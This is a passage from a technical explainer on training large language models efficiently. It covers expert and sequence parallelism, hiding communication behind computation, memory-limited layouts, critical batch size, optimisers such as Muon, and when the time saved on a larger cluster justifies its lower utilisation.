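The standard time on 64 H100s is very close to the estimate, partly by luck, since an eighth of the data never leaves the server. The time jumps most between 8 and 16 H100s, when the exchange first has to leave the server. Dash and Wang also found that all-to-all bandwidth on Frontier's AMD chips fell sharply as soon as a second server took part. All 64 GB200s share one rack, and their time hardly rises.

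DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, each with four exchanges. With the standard software, these exchanges take about 2.1 seconds per sequence in total on the H100s and 0.2 seconds in the GB200 rack. The arithmetic for one sequence would take 0.9 seconds at the H100's peak and 0.36 seconds at the GB200's. If the chips compute at half their peak, communication would take 53% of the time on the H100s and 22% in the rack. These are rough estimates, but NVIDIA's figures for unoptimised training are similar, at 40–60% across servers and around 20% within a rack.

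Chips also wait when the router sends some experts more tokens than others. Dash and Wang trained a small model with 16 experts, and the load evened out only after almost a billion tokens. They propose moving popular experts between chips to spread the work, which they estimate would take less than 5% of training time.

### Sequence parallelism

Engineers can split a long sequence across chips so that each handles a different part. This is sequence parallelism, which NVIDIA calls context parallelism. Most of a layer processes each token independently, so the chips don't need to communicate, but attention needs data from tokens on other chips. NVIDIA recommends the method for sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more and advises against it below 4,000, where the overhead usually outweighs the benefit.

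The parts also require different amounts of work, because a late token attends to more earlier tokens than an early one. For Beam's long-context training, Reflection cut each document into twice as many pieces as there were chips and gave each chip one early piece and one late piece. With four chips, for example, the first chip gets the first and eighth pieces.

A different technique with the same name splits only normalisation and similar small operations along the sequence, within a group of chips that already uses tensor parallelism. It adds no communication and saves memory. Hagemann and colleagues gained 2–6 percentage points of MFU from it on their larger models, because the memory it freed let them split the weights less.

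### Hiding communication behind computation

Much of this communication need not delay a step if the chip can do other work in the meantime. If a transfer takes 30 milliseconds and independent computation takes 50, running them at the same time takes 50 milliseconds instead of 80. Narayanan, the first author of a 2021 paper on Megatron-LM, notes in lecture slides that this overlap is most effective when the communication is shorter than the computation.

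Gradients are the easiest data to send while the chips are computing. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so that layer's gradients are ready while the chips are still working through the earlier ones. In Beam's training, the GPUs sent gradients in fixed-size buckets during the backward pass and collected the updated weights the same way during the next forward pass.

Communication is harder to overlap with computation in tensor and expert parallelism, because the next operation needs the data in transit. For MoE models, NVIDIA's engineers run the forward pass of one microbatch alongside the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other communicates. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, with the experts spread over 64 GPUs, expert communication took 30–40% of each step even with a fast dispatch program. Overlap hid 93% of that time and brought the visible share below 5%. Some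 communication stays visible because the first forward pass and the last backward pass have nothing to overlap with.

Overlap also slows computation, because a GPU needs some of its processor blocks to move data. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, the dispatch program reserved 20 blocks per GPU, which made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. In the Piper formula, overlap therefore raises the compute fraction but lowers hardware efficiency. Cutting visible communication from 35% to 5% of the step would speed up training by 46% if nothing else changed, but by only 17% if all the chip's computing also became 20% less efficient. The real gain is probably in between, since matrix multiplication takes up less than half of the execution time in this model.

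Reflection ran into a similar conflict while tuning Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* traces the problem to RMSNorm, a normalisation kernel that does almost none of the model's FLOPs but occupied so many processor blocks that the communication kernels running at the same time couldn't get enough of them. Transfers stalled, and the GPUs had to wait for data. The engineers replaced the kernel with a faster version from another NVIDIA library, which left room for communication without permanently reserving blocks for it. The change cut step time by 10%, equivalent to a relative rise of 11% in MFU. With the old kernel, Beam's final MFU would have been about 19% instead of 21%.

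Engineers also have to stop individual chips from falling behind, because a collective exchange is only as fast as its slowest chip. The software on each GPU's host computer periodically pauses to clean up memory. At Reflection, these pauses came at different times on different machines, so it turned off the automatic clean-up and ran it on all the machines together every 50 steps.

### Which layouts are fastest?

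Large runs usually combine several of these methods. NVIDIA advises splitting the model as little as memory allows, keeping tensor and expert parallelism on the fast links, and using pipeline parallelism across servers. Narayanan's slides show this for Nemotron-4 340B, a dense NVIDIA model, which uses all its weights for every token. Each matrix was split across 8 GPUs and the layers across 12 stages, so one copy of the model used 96 GPUs. A run with 64 copies used 6,144 GPUs and reached 41% of peak.

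In 2023, Hagemann and colleagues timed hundreds of layouts for dense Llama models on up to 256 A100s. Their best MFU was 70.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 59.6% for the 65-billion one. The smaller model fitted on a single GPU, so only its optimiser state needed sharding. Microbatches of one sequence worked best because they used the least memory and kept the pipeline bubble small. For the 65-billion-parameter model, splitting matrices across 2 GPUs and layers across 8 stages beat a 4 × 4 layout, and an 8 × 2 layout was considerably worse. Earlier research had favoured an even split, but newer attention and normalisation kernels changed the result.

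Teams today would struggle to match those percentages. Beam's GB300s do arithmetic about seven times faster than A100s, but their network links are only twice as fast, so with the same layout the GPUs would spend a larger share of their time waiting on the network. MoE models make this worse because they do less arithmetic per token than dense models of the same size.

In *MoE Parallel Folding*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared five strategies for MoE models on NVIDIA's H100 cluster Eos. They used 16-bit numbers and batches of 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and tuned each strategy to find its best layout. Mixtral 8x22B has eight large experts and uses two per token. Llama3-8x70B is a model they built by giving Llama 3 70B eight experts. Qwen2-57B has 64 small experts and uses eight per token, and "fine-grained Mixtral" is Mixtral 8x22B with its experts split into smaller ones in the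 same way.

| Strategy | Mixtral 8x22B, 128 GPUs | Llama3-8x70B, 256 GPUs | Qwen2-57B, 64 GPUs | Fine-grained Mixtral, 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP | 4.3% | out of memory | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| FSDP with expert parallelism | 23.4% | 19.6% | 25.4% | 9.0% |
| Tensor, expert and data parallelism | 36.6% | out of memory | 23.1% | 8.7% |
| Megatron Core (adds pipeline parallelism) | 46.3% | 38.8% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
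| Megatron Core with Parallel Folding | 49.3% | 41.6% | 39.0% | 28.8% |

FSDP's utilisation stays below 10% because each GPU has to fetch the weights of every expert, including those that few of its tokens use. Mixtral 8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, or 282 GB of 16-bit weights. Moving three times that amount per step at 50 GB per second would take roughly 17 seconds, while the arithmetic for each GPU's two sequences takes about 2 seconds at peak speed. The best FSDP layout for this model, which also split each matrix across eight GPUs, still reached only 4.3%.

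Parallel Folding lets attention layers and expert layers use different layouts, which older software did not allow. Splitting the large attention matrices works well, but splitting small experts leaves fragments that compute inefficiently and need extra communication. For Mixtral 8x22B, the older software split each expert in two and spread the experts over four positions, which took up eight GPUs. Folding let the same eight GPUs hold one whole expert each, while the attention matrices stayed split across pairs of GPUs. This raised MFU by only 3 points for the standard model but by almost 12 for the fine-grained one.

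Liu and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, ran all five strategies in NVIDIA's software. A team that specialises in FSDP might have reached a higher MFU with it, though hardly enough to close a tenfold gap. Liu and colleagues also dropped any tokens that would have overloaded an expert, and NVIDIA forced balanced routing in its 2026 benchmarks. In ordinary training, uneven load across experts would lower the MFU a little further.

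In strong-scaling tests, which added GPUs while keeping the total work per step fixed, going from 128 to 1,024 GPUs lowered MFU from 52.2% to 44.9% for Mixtral 8x22B with folding, and from 43.7% to 41.5% for the larger Llama3-8x70B. Sequence length had a modest effect as long as the GPUs could share the extra work. Mixtral's MFU was 47.6% with 16,000-token sequences on 128 GPUs and 42.9% with 128,000-token sequences on 1,024 GPUs.

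Switching Mixtral to 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak arithmetic speed, made training only 1.3 times faster because the other parts of each training step did not speed up as much.

Piper instead adds pipeline stages on Frontier, a machine whose network suits scientific simulations better than AI training. The extra stages let the chips that share a layer's experts sit in the same server or in a few neighbouring ones. A program predicts which layouts will fit in memory, then ranks those by expected MFU. Dash and Wang report that Piper reaches 2–3.5 times the MFU of X-MoE, an earlier system for Frontier. X-MoE had reached 5.23% on a model of 545 billion parameters. Part of Piper's advantage comes from scale, since it trained the comparison models on 8 to 512 GPUs, whereas X-MoE used 256 to 1,024. But fitting a model on fewer chips is one benefit of a good layout.

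### When memory rules out the fast layout

The layout that should be fastest often needs more memory than the GPUs have. NVIDIA calculated what DeepSeek-V3 needs on 256 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and the experts spread over 64 GPUs. Each GPU would have to hold 199.5 GB, including 131 GB of activations, but an H100 has only 80 GB. Reordering one calculation saves 26 GB without a performance penalty, recomputing a few operations that need little compute saves 42 GB, and 8-bit activations save 16 GB. Even if these savings add up in full, about 115 GB remains. A team would then have to recompute more, move data to the host computer's memory or split the model across more GPUs. This is probably one reason NVIDIA benchmarked the model on 1,024 H100s but only 256 GB200s.

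All of these options can lower MFU. Recomputing a whole MoE layer repeats the exchange of tokens between chips as well as the arithmetic, and splitting the model further adds communication. In the 2023 experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model with sequences of 8,192 tokens didn't fit in memory without full recomputation, even when Hagemann and colleagues split its matrices four ways and its layers across 16 stages. They couldn't split the matrices eight ways because the model's 52 attention heads don't divide evenly by eight. A normalisation kernel that used less memory later made the recomputation unnecessary.

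Saving memory can speed up training even when the saving takes time. NVIDIA tested this by moving activations to the host computer's memory until the backward pass needed them. On DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA kept the layout the same, and memory use fell from 169 to 151 GB per GPU while throughput fell by 1.6%. On Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the engineers used the freed memory for a better layout, in which they stopped splitting matrices between pairs of GPUs and spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16. Memory use barely changed, from 172 to 175 GB per GPU, but throughput rose by 15%, from 800 to 920 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

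## How does batch size limit what a large cluster can use?

Even the best layout leaves some waiting in every step, and adding accelerators does not shorten it. The waiting lowers MFU more when each accelerator has less computing to do per step. That amount depends on the global batch, which is the number of tokens the cluster processes before each weight update. A team that gets more accelerators can divide the same batch among them, which lowers MFU, or enlarge the batch, which keeps MFU up. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the model learns less from each token, so training can take longer despite the higher MFU.

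### Strong and weak scaling

In strong scaling, a team adds accelerators and keeps the global batch fixed, so the per-device batch (each accelerator's share) shrinks. In weak scaling, the team enlarges the global batch in proportion, so the per-device batch stays the same. Google Cloud's *Training on TPU slices* recommends weak scaling, so a team that used a batch of 1,024 on 8 TPU cores would use 4,096 on 32 cores. With a smaller batch, the speed won't rise in proportion to the number of cores.

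A simple model of the step time shows why. Let W be the time one accelerator would need for all the computing in a step, n the number of accelerators, and c the communication time that the chips can't hide behind computation:

$$t(n) = \frac{W}{n} + c$$

Adding accelerators shrinks W/n but not c, so computing takes up a smaller share of the step. MFU is that share multiplied by the chips' hardware efficiency. The table assumes 50% hardware efficiency, c = 0.5 seconds and W = 8,192 seconds.

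| Accelerators | Computing per step | Step time | Speed-up | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 s | 8.5 s | 1× | 47% |
| 4,096 | 2 s | 2.5 s | 3.4× | 40% |
| 16,384 | 0.5 s | 1 s | 8.5× | 25% |
| 65,536 | 0.125 s | 0.625 s | 13.6× | 10% |

The cluster in the last row has 64 times as many accelerators as the one in the first but trains less than 14 times as fast. No cluster could reduce the step time below half a second, a 17-fold speed-up over the first row. Under weak scaling, W would grow in proportion to n, so every row would have a step time of 8.5 seconds and an MFU of 47%.

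The decline can be hard to see on small clusters. Willison (2022) quotes a strong-scaling measurement in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained 3.9 times as fast on 4 servers as on one, and 14.4 times as fast on 16, which the engineers called near-linear. The step-time model fits the 16-server figure if c is about 0.75% of the computing time on one server, and it then correctly gives 3.9 for 4 servers. With the same c, 64 servers would be about 44 times as fast as one, and the maximum speedup would be around 135 times. Two measurements are weak support for this extrapolation, but they do show that near-linear scaling at one size is little evidence of how well a cluster several times larger would scale.

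The model is too pessimistic about communication. The gradient exchange in data parallelism doesn't depend on the amount of text, so it belongs in c, but the traffic from tensor and expert parallelism shrinks along with the per-device batch. The model is too optimistic in other respects, because hardware efficiency tends to fall when each chip has less to do, and a larger group is more likely to contain a slow chip. Each copy of the model must also process at least one sequence per step, so once the batch reaches that limit, a team can use more accelerators only by splitting the model further.

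### Why larger batches need more tokens

Weak scaling appears to have no drawback in this model because the model counts tokens per second and ignores how much the network learns from them. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction in which to change the weights. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch is nearly as good as taking two steps. With a very large batch the estimate is already close to exact. Two such batches would give almost the same gradient, so processing both before the update is mostly wasted work.

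McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They approximated the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, by a quadratic curve around the current weights. With the best step size for each batch, a step on a batch of size B then makes 1/(1 + B\*/B) of the progress that a noise-free gradient would allow. B\* is the critical batch size. A run that makes only that fraction of the possible progress per step needs more steps in the same proportion, and multiplying the steps by B gives the tokens:

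$$\text{steps} = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B^*}{B}\right) \qquad \text{tokens} = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B^*}\right)$$

S_min is the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch, E_min is the number of tokens it would need with a tiny one, and B\* equals E_min/S_min. At B = B\*, the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of tokens. Quadrupling the batch from there cuts the steps from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum but raises the tokens from 2 to 5 times the minimum.

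McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to predict B\* without training to completion. Their gradient noise scale measures how much the gradient varies between examples relative to its size. Across eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. They found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, so a batch that is too large at the start of a run can be fine later.

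Later papers on language models often use "critical batch size" for the largest batch that does no noticeable harm. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, under which training with a batch of B\* takes twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch of B\*/10 would take 10% more than the minimum, so critical batch sizes from different papers are not interchangeable.

### How a higher MFU can mean a slower run

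Combining the two models shows what happens when a team enlarges the batch to fill its cluster. This example uses the 16,384 accelerators from the earlier table and assumes that the batch there was exactly B\*. The last column compares the time to reach the same loss.

| Global batch | Step time | MFU | Steps (× minimum) | Tokens (× minimum) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ B\* | 0.625 s | 10% | 5 | 1.25 | 1.6× |
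| B\* | 1 s | 25% | 2 | 2 | 1× |
| 4 B\* | 2.5 s | 40% | 1.25 | 5 | 1.6× |
| 16 B\* | 8.5 s | 47% | 1.06 | 17 | 4.5× |

MFU can rise while training slows down. On the same hardware, the run would take 56% longer at 4 B\*, where MFU is 40%, than it would at 25% MFU, and four and a half times as long at 16 B\*, where MFU is 47%. One way to correct for this is to divide MFU by the token multiple, which gives 8%, 12.5%, 8% and 2.8% for the four rows. These figures are proportional to the real speed of training.

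The fastest batch in this combined model has a neat form. Let B_c be the batch at which computing takes exactly as long as the unhidden communication. The training time is shortest at

$$B_{\text{fastest}} = \sqrt{B^* \times B_c}$$

In the example B_c happens to equal B\*, so the fastest batch is B\* too. On four times as many accelerators, B_c would be four times as large, but the fastest batch would only double. Each accelerator would then do half as much work per step, and MFU would fall from 25% to about 17%, although the run would take 44% less time. So MFU falls as a cluster grows, even when the batch is chosen to minimise run time. MFU alone doesn't show whether the time saved justifies the extra device-hours.

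Real training is more complicated than either formula, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) also notes that a larger batch may raise each device's MFU while increasing the FLOPs needed to reach the same loss. The paper therefore compares training methods by the time and number of devices needed to reach a target loss.

### How large is the critical batch today?

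Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on Ai2's OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from different points in training and continued each one for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes, raising the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical size at each checkpoint as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, for both models. The gradient noise scale, the 2018 shortcut, gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower, so it doesn't seem reliable for language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient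 descent, whereas these models use AdamW, the standard optimiser, which adapts the update for each weight.

If the critical batch size grows during training, it may help to increase the batch size to match. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the batch size at 168 billion and again at 503 billion tokens. They compared this with fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents, and finished every run with 50 billion tokens at a falling learning rate.

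| Batch schedule | Steps saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | – | 2.5486 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

The growing batch had the lowest loss, but the three losses differ by less than the 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues treated as a tie when measuring the critical batch size. The differences were larger on question-answering tasks, where the small fixed batch did best and the large one worst. On this evidence, the large batch saved three-quarters of the steps with a small drop in quality, which a team short of time might well accept.

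Longer runs also tolerate larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law that other researchers fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch depends mainly on the total number of training tokens, D:

$$B^* = 22.91 \times D^{0.47}$$

This gives a batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion, the range the paper covers. To be safe, the researchers cut each batch size by 20% and rounded it down to a power of two, which leaves 2.1 million tokens for the 152-billion-token run. For a run of 608 billion tokens, the law gives 7.9 million, about half the plateau in the OLMo measurements. That difference is reasonable because the critical batch size is lower early in a run.

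Extending the law to the 23.8 trillion tokens of Beam's pretraining gives a batch of 44 million tokens, though Beam's run used more than 150 times as much data as the longest run in the paper. That batch would hold about 2,700 of Beam's 16,384-token sequences, fewer than one for every two of its 6,144 GPUs. On a cluster ten times as large, about 23 GPUs would have to share each sequence, and MFU would presumably fall.

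The law is only a rough guide even for short runs. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens it gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) places it above 2 million. The best achievable loss varied by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and was within 0.004 at 2 million. The researchers retuned the learning rate for each batch size, and the best value grew slightly faster than the square root of the batch size.

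A batch can also be too small. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of up to 1 billion parameters with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. The learning rate stayed constant for most of each run, a schedule used for many recent models. Early on, small batches needed fewer tokens than large ones to reach a given loss, as the 2018 formula predicts, but later they needed more. Under this schedule, one batch size minimises the tokens needed to reach a given loss, and that batch size rises as the loss falls.

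This reversal probably comes partly from the setup, because Zhou and colleagues used one learning rate for every batch size, while the 2018 formula assumes the best step size for each. At a fixed learning rate, the noise in small batches can stop the loss from falling further, and lowering the rate at the end of a run would recover some of the difference. Still, the finding means that a bigger batch sometimes both improves a large cluster's MFU and saves tokens. In a larger experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens in stages, and the loss stayed below that of a run with a fixed batch of 4 million.

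### Optimisers that tolerate larger batches

The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser. AdamW scales the update for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, evens out the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that a few directions don't dominate it. Shampoo and SOAP do something similar using running statistics on the rows and columns of each matrix.

To compare Muon with AdamW, Essential AI trained models of 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. They used 8 TPUs for the smallest batches and 128 for the largest, as a team would if it added hardware to finish sooner, and MFU was close to 50%. At every target loss tested, on both web text and Python code, Muon gave a better trade-off between training time and number of devices. It needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and this advantage held steady or grew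 with batch size. Models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2.

Muon does more arithmetic per update, and MFU doesn't count the update. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts the overhead at typically 10–20%. If a step took 15% longer, an MFU of 40% would drop to 35%, and the extra time would almost exactly cancel a 12–13% saving in tokens. The overhead shrinks with a larger per-device batch, because the update takes the same time however many tokens are in the batch. Muon therefore helps most when each accelerator has a large batch to process. The Essential AI runs were faster with Muon even though the researchers describe their implementation as naive.

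Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much a better optimiser could raise the limit on useful batch size. They counted the training steps that 150-million-parameter models needed to reach a loss of 3.4. With AdamW, the count stopped falling at a batch of about 4 million tokens. With Muon and SOAP, it fell until about 12 million and changed little between there and 40 million. With Gauss-Newton, a method that uses much fuller information about the curvature of the loss, it was still falling at 40 million.

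Abreu and colleagues also gave every method the same 3 billion tokens. AdamW reached a loss of 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens but ended above 4.4 with batches of 120 million. Gauss-Newton reached 3.45 with the larger batches in 20 steps. It is not a practical option yet, because the implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training, and the paper presents it as a way to find out what is possible. The models were also tiny by current standards.

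A team that enlarges its batch usually has to retune. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimisers by training a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each optimiser separately at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it was third and Shampoo was best. The paper also tested 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings to a larger batch. The best rule raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size up to 512,000 tokens, but left it unchanged at 1 million and above. The search for new settings also uses device-hours, which aren't counted in the final run's MFU.

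One of their experiments suggests why no single rule works. They switched a run from batches of 128,000 tokens to 2 million partway through, which raised the loss. Then they repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss curves most steeply. This removed 35–59.5% of the increase in loss at most points in training, while doing the same for 768 random directions removed almost none of it. So the critical batch size may be an average over many directions, a few of which reach their limit at much smaller batch sizes than the rest.

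In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA test batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens on much bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They say they make the global batch as large as they can without losing quality, because this spreads data-parallel communication over more computation and so raises GPU utilisation. Most of their models are MoE models, which have an advantage at these batch sizes because the router sends each expert only a fraction of the batch. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts per token, as Beam does, each expert processes on average about 3 million tokens of a 100-million-token batch, while the parts of the model that every token passes through process all 100 million.

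Khona and colleagues compared benchmark scores for a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, after training on 3 trillion tokens. In the runs with larger batches, the batch size started at 2 million tokens and doubled in stages.

| Benchmark score (%) | AdamW, 25M batch | Muon, 25M | Muon, 50M | Muon, 75M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
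| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Maths average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

Tripling the batch cut the number of steps from about 120,000 to a little over 40,000, and most scores moved by a point or less, which could easily be noise. The exception was MMLU-Pro, where Muon's score fell by 1.4 points at the doubled batch and 2.6 at the tripled one. In a separate comparison on 1 trillion tokens, AdamW did worse with a doubled batch, even with the same gradual increase. Khona and colleagues did not retune AdamW's other settings for the larger batch, so the gap between the two optimisers may be smaller than it looks.

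## When is a shorter training run worth lower utilisation?

MFU falls as a cluster grows, though tuning the batch and the optimiser slows the fall. A team that can get more accelerators has to decide whether finishing sooner justifies the extra device-hours. That depends on how much useful work the added accelerators do, what a device-hour costs and how much finishing a day sooner is worth.

### Time and device-hours

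The length of a training run is

$$T = \frac{F}{n \cdot P \cdot \text{MFU}(n)}$$

where F is the total number of FLOPs the model requires, n is the number of accelerators, P is the peak throughput of each, and MFU(n) is the utilisation the team gets with n of them. F stays the same as long as the team doesn't enlarge the batch so much that the model needs more tokens. The run then gets shorter whenever n × MFU(n) rises. Doubling the accelerators therefore saves time unless MFU falls by half or more.

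Device-hours are n × T, so n cancels out:

$$\text{device-hours} = \frac{F}{P \cdot \text{MFU}(n)}$$

For a given model and chip, the device-hours depend only on MFU, and any fall in MFU raises them.

Suppose a run takes 100 days on 4,096 accelerators at an MFU of 45%, and MFU falls to 30% on 16,384 accelerators. The smaller cluster does as much work as 1,843 accelerators at peak, and the larger one does as much as 4,915, so the larger cluster finishes the run in 37.5 days. Device-hours rise 1.5 times, from 9.8 million to 14.7 million.

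The 30% overstates what the extra accelerators contribute. The team added 12,288 of them and gained the equivalent of 3,072 at full peak, which is a marginal utilisation of 25%:

$$\text{marginal utilisation} = \frac{n_2 \cdot \text{MFU}_2 - n_1 \cdot \text{MFU}_1}{n_2 - n_1}$$

The 12,288 added accelerators run at 30% utilisation, but adding them also lowers the original 4,096 from 45% to 30%, so their net contribution is equivalent to running at 25%. A manager who could use the added accelerators for other work should compare their utilisation there with 25%.

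### The break-even point

The larger cluster is worth using if the value of the days saved exceeds the cost of the extra device-hours. If V is the value of a day and c is the price of a device-hour, the condition is

$$V \cdot (T_1 - T_2) > c \cdot (D_2 - D_1)$$

where D is the device-hours for each cluster. At an assumed price of $3 per device-hour, the extra 4.9 million device-hours cost $14.7 million. They save 62.5 days, so finishing sooner pays if a day is worth more than about $236,000.

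A little algebra turns this into a rule that needs only the two utilisation figures and the daily cost of the smaller cluster:

$$\text{cost of a day saved} = c \cdot 24 \cdot n_1 \cdot \left(\frac{\text{MFU}_1}{\text{marginal utilisation}} - 1\right)$$

In the example, the original MFU is 45% and the marginal utilisation is 25%, so the term in brackets is 45/25 − 1, or 0.8. The 4,096 accelerators cost $295,000 a day, so each day saved costs 80% of that, or $236,000. If marginal utilisation were half the original MFU, each day saved would cost as much as a day on the original cluster.

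Suppose a team choosing between 4,096 and 16,384 accelerators could also use 8,192, at an MFU of 40%. Each row below compares a cluster with the one in the row above.

| Accelerators | MFU | Days | Device-hours | Marginal utilisation | Cost of each day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 45% | 100 | 9.8 million | – | – |
| 8,192 | 40% | 56.3 | 11.1 million | 35% | $84,000 |
| 16,384 | 30% | 37.5 | 14.7 million | 20% | $590,000 |

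The break-even test has to compare each size with the next size down. If a day is worth $500,000, going straight from 4,096 to 16,384 passes the test with a net gain of $16.5 million. But stopping at 8,192 gains $18.2 million, because saving the last 19 days costs more than they are worth.

The earlier model of step time, in which every step includes a fixed wait, gives a rule for where to stop. In that model, the marginal utilisation of the next accelerator is MFU squared divided by hardware efficiency. It follows that the best MFU is

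$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{hardware efficiency}}{1 + v}$$

where v is the value of a day divided by what the cluster costs per day. If hardware efficiency is 50% and a day is worth exactly what the cluster costs, the team should add accelerators until MFU falls to 25%. If a day is worth three times as much, it should go down to 12.5%. Real overhead tends to grow with the cluster, so in practice a team should stop adding accelerators somewhat sooner. Even so, for a team in a hurry, a utilisation that looks dreadful on a dashboard might be about right.

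### What is a day worth?

The most obvious reason to shorten a training run is to release the model sooner. NVIDIA says efficient scaling shortens the "time to revenue", and CoreWeave makes the same point about time to market. Neither company quantifies the benefit, and both sell accelerators or rent them out.

The value of an earlier release depends heavily on what ends the model's sales. Suppose the model earns $500,000 a day in profit for 400 days, or $200 million in total. If sales end when a rival releases something better, on a date the team can't affect, releasing the model 62.5 days earlier adds about $31 million in profit. If sales end when the team's own next model replaces it, and that model also comes out 62.5 days earlier, the team earns the same $200 million 62.5 days sooner. At 10% interest, that is worth about $3.4 million, much less than the $14.7 million cost of releasing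 early.

Faster feedback can matter more than the release date. Suppose a team with 16,384 accelerators has four runs to do, each the size of the one in the example. If it does them side by side on 4,096 accelerators each, all four finish on day 100. If each uses the whole cluster in turn, they finish on days 37.5, 75, 112.5 and 150. The last result comes 50 days later, but the team has two results before day 100. If those make the other two runs unnecessary, the team finishes on day 75 and uses 29 million device-hours instead of 39 million, despite the lower MFU. If it needs all four results regardless, running them side by side is better.

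A slow run also falls behind progress elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, worked out how long a run should last if a team has a fixed budget for hardware and a fixed deadline. Starting later lets the team buy better chips but leaves less time to use them. If the team starts at time S and the deadline is T, the computing it gets is proportional to

$$H(S) \cdot (T - S)$$

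where H(S) is the FLOP/s that a dollar buys at time S. If H grows at a rate g, the product is largest when T − S = 1/g. Epoch AI put g at about 0.281 per year for GPUs, which means that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years. The best run would then last 3.55 years.

That is far longer than any real run, but the estimate counts only hardware progress. In a later analysis, Epoch AI says that runs longer than about nine months are probably suboptimal. By the same formula, nine months corresponds to a g of about 1.33, or nearly fourfold progress per year. Better training methods presumably account for most of the difference.

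This sets an upper limit on a run's length but gives no reason to shorten a 100-day run. The same growth rate can, however, help a team that rents its accelerators estimate what each day saved is worth. With 8,192 accelerators instead of 4,096, the team in the example could start 44 days later and still finish on the same date. At a g of 1.33, chips and methods would be about 17% better by then, which more than covers the 12.5% increase in device-hours. With 16,384, the team could start another 19 days later and gain about 7% more, but it would need 33% more device-hours than with 8,192. By this estimate, progress alone would justify doubling to 8,192 accelerators but not doubling again. The estimate is crude, because improvements don't arrive a little each day and a team that already owns its chips benefits only from the better methods.

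Developers of the largest models seem to have often preferred more computing to an earlier finish. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times per year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI notes that developers who can't lengthen their runs could use more chips instead. That would presumably mean accepting lower MFU.

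Ageing hardware is a reason to keep accelerators busy, but it favours a shorter run on a larger cluster only if the added accelerators would otherwise be idle. Epoch AI found that chip designs stay in use for training frontier models for a median of 2.7 years. In NVIDIA's November 2026 benchmark results, its new Vera Rubin chips did 1.4 to 2 times as much work per GPU as its GB300s. If an owner spreads the price of 12,288 accelerators evenly over 2.7 years, leaving them idle for 100 days wastes the price of about 1,250 of them. This slightly overstates the loss, since older chips are still useful for other work. A team can also avoid the loss by running something else on the accelerators. If there is nothing else to run, the extra device-hours cost little more than electricity, so almost any positive marginal utilisation is worthwhile.

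### What happens when teams compete on time

MLPerf Training is a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, it measures how fast systems can train models to a target quality. Entrants can't win by processing tokens quickly in batches so large that the model learns little from them. The benchmarks also don't penalise entrants for using more GPUs, so the results show how short training can get when device-hours don't count.

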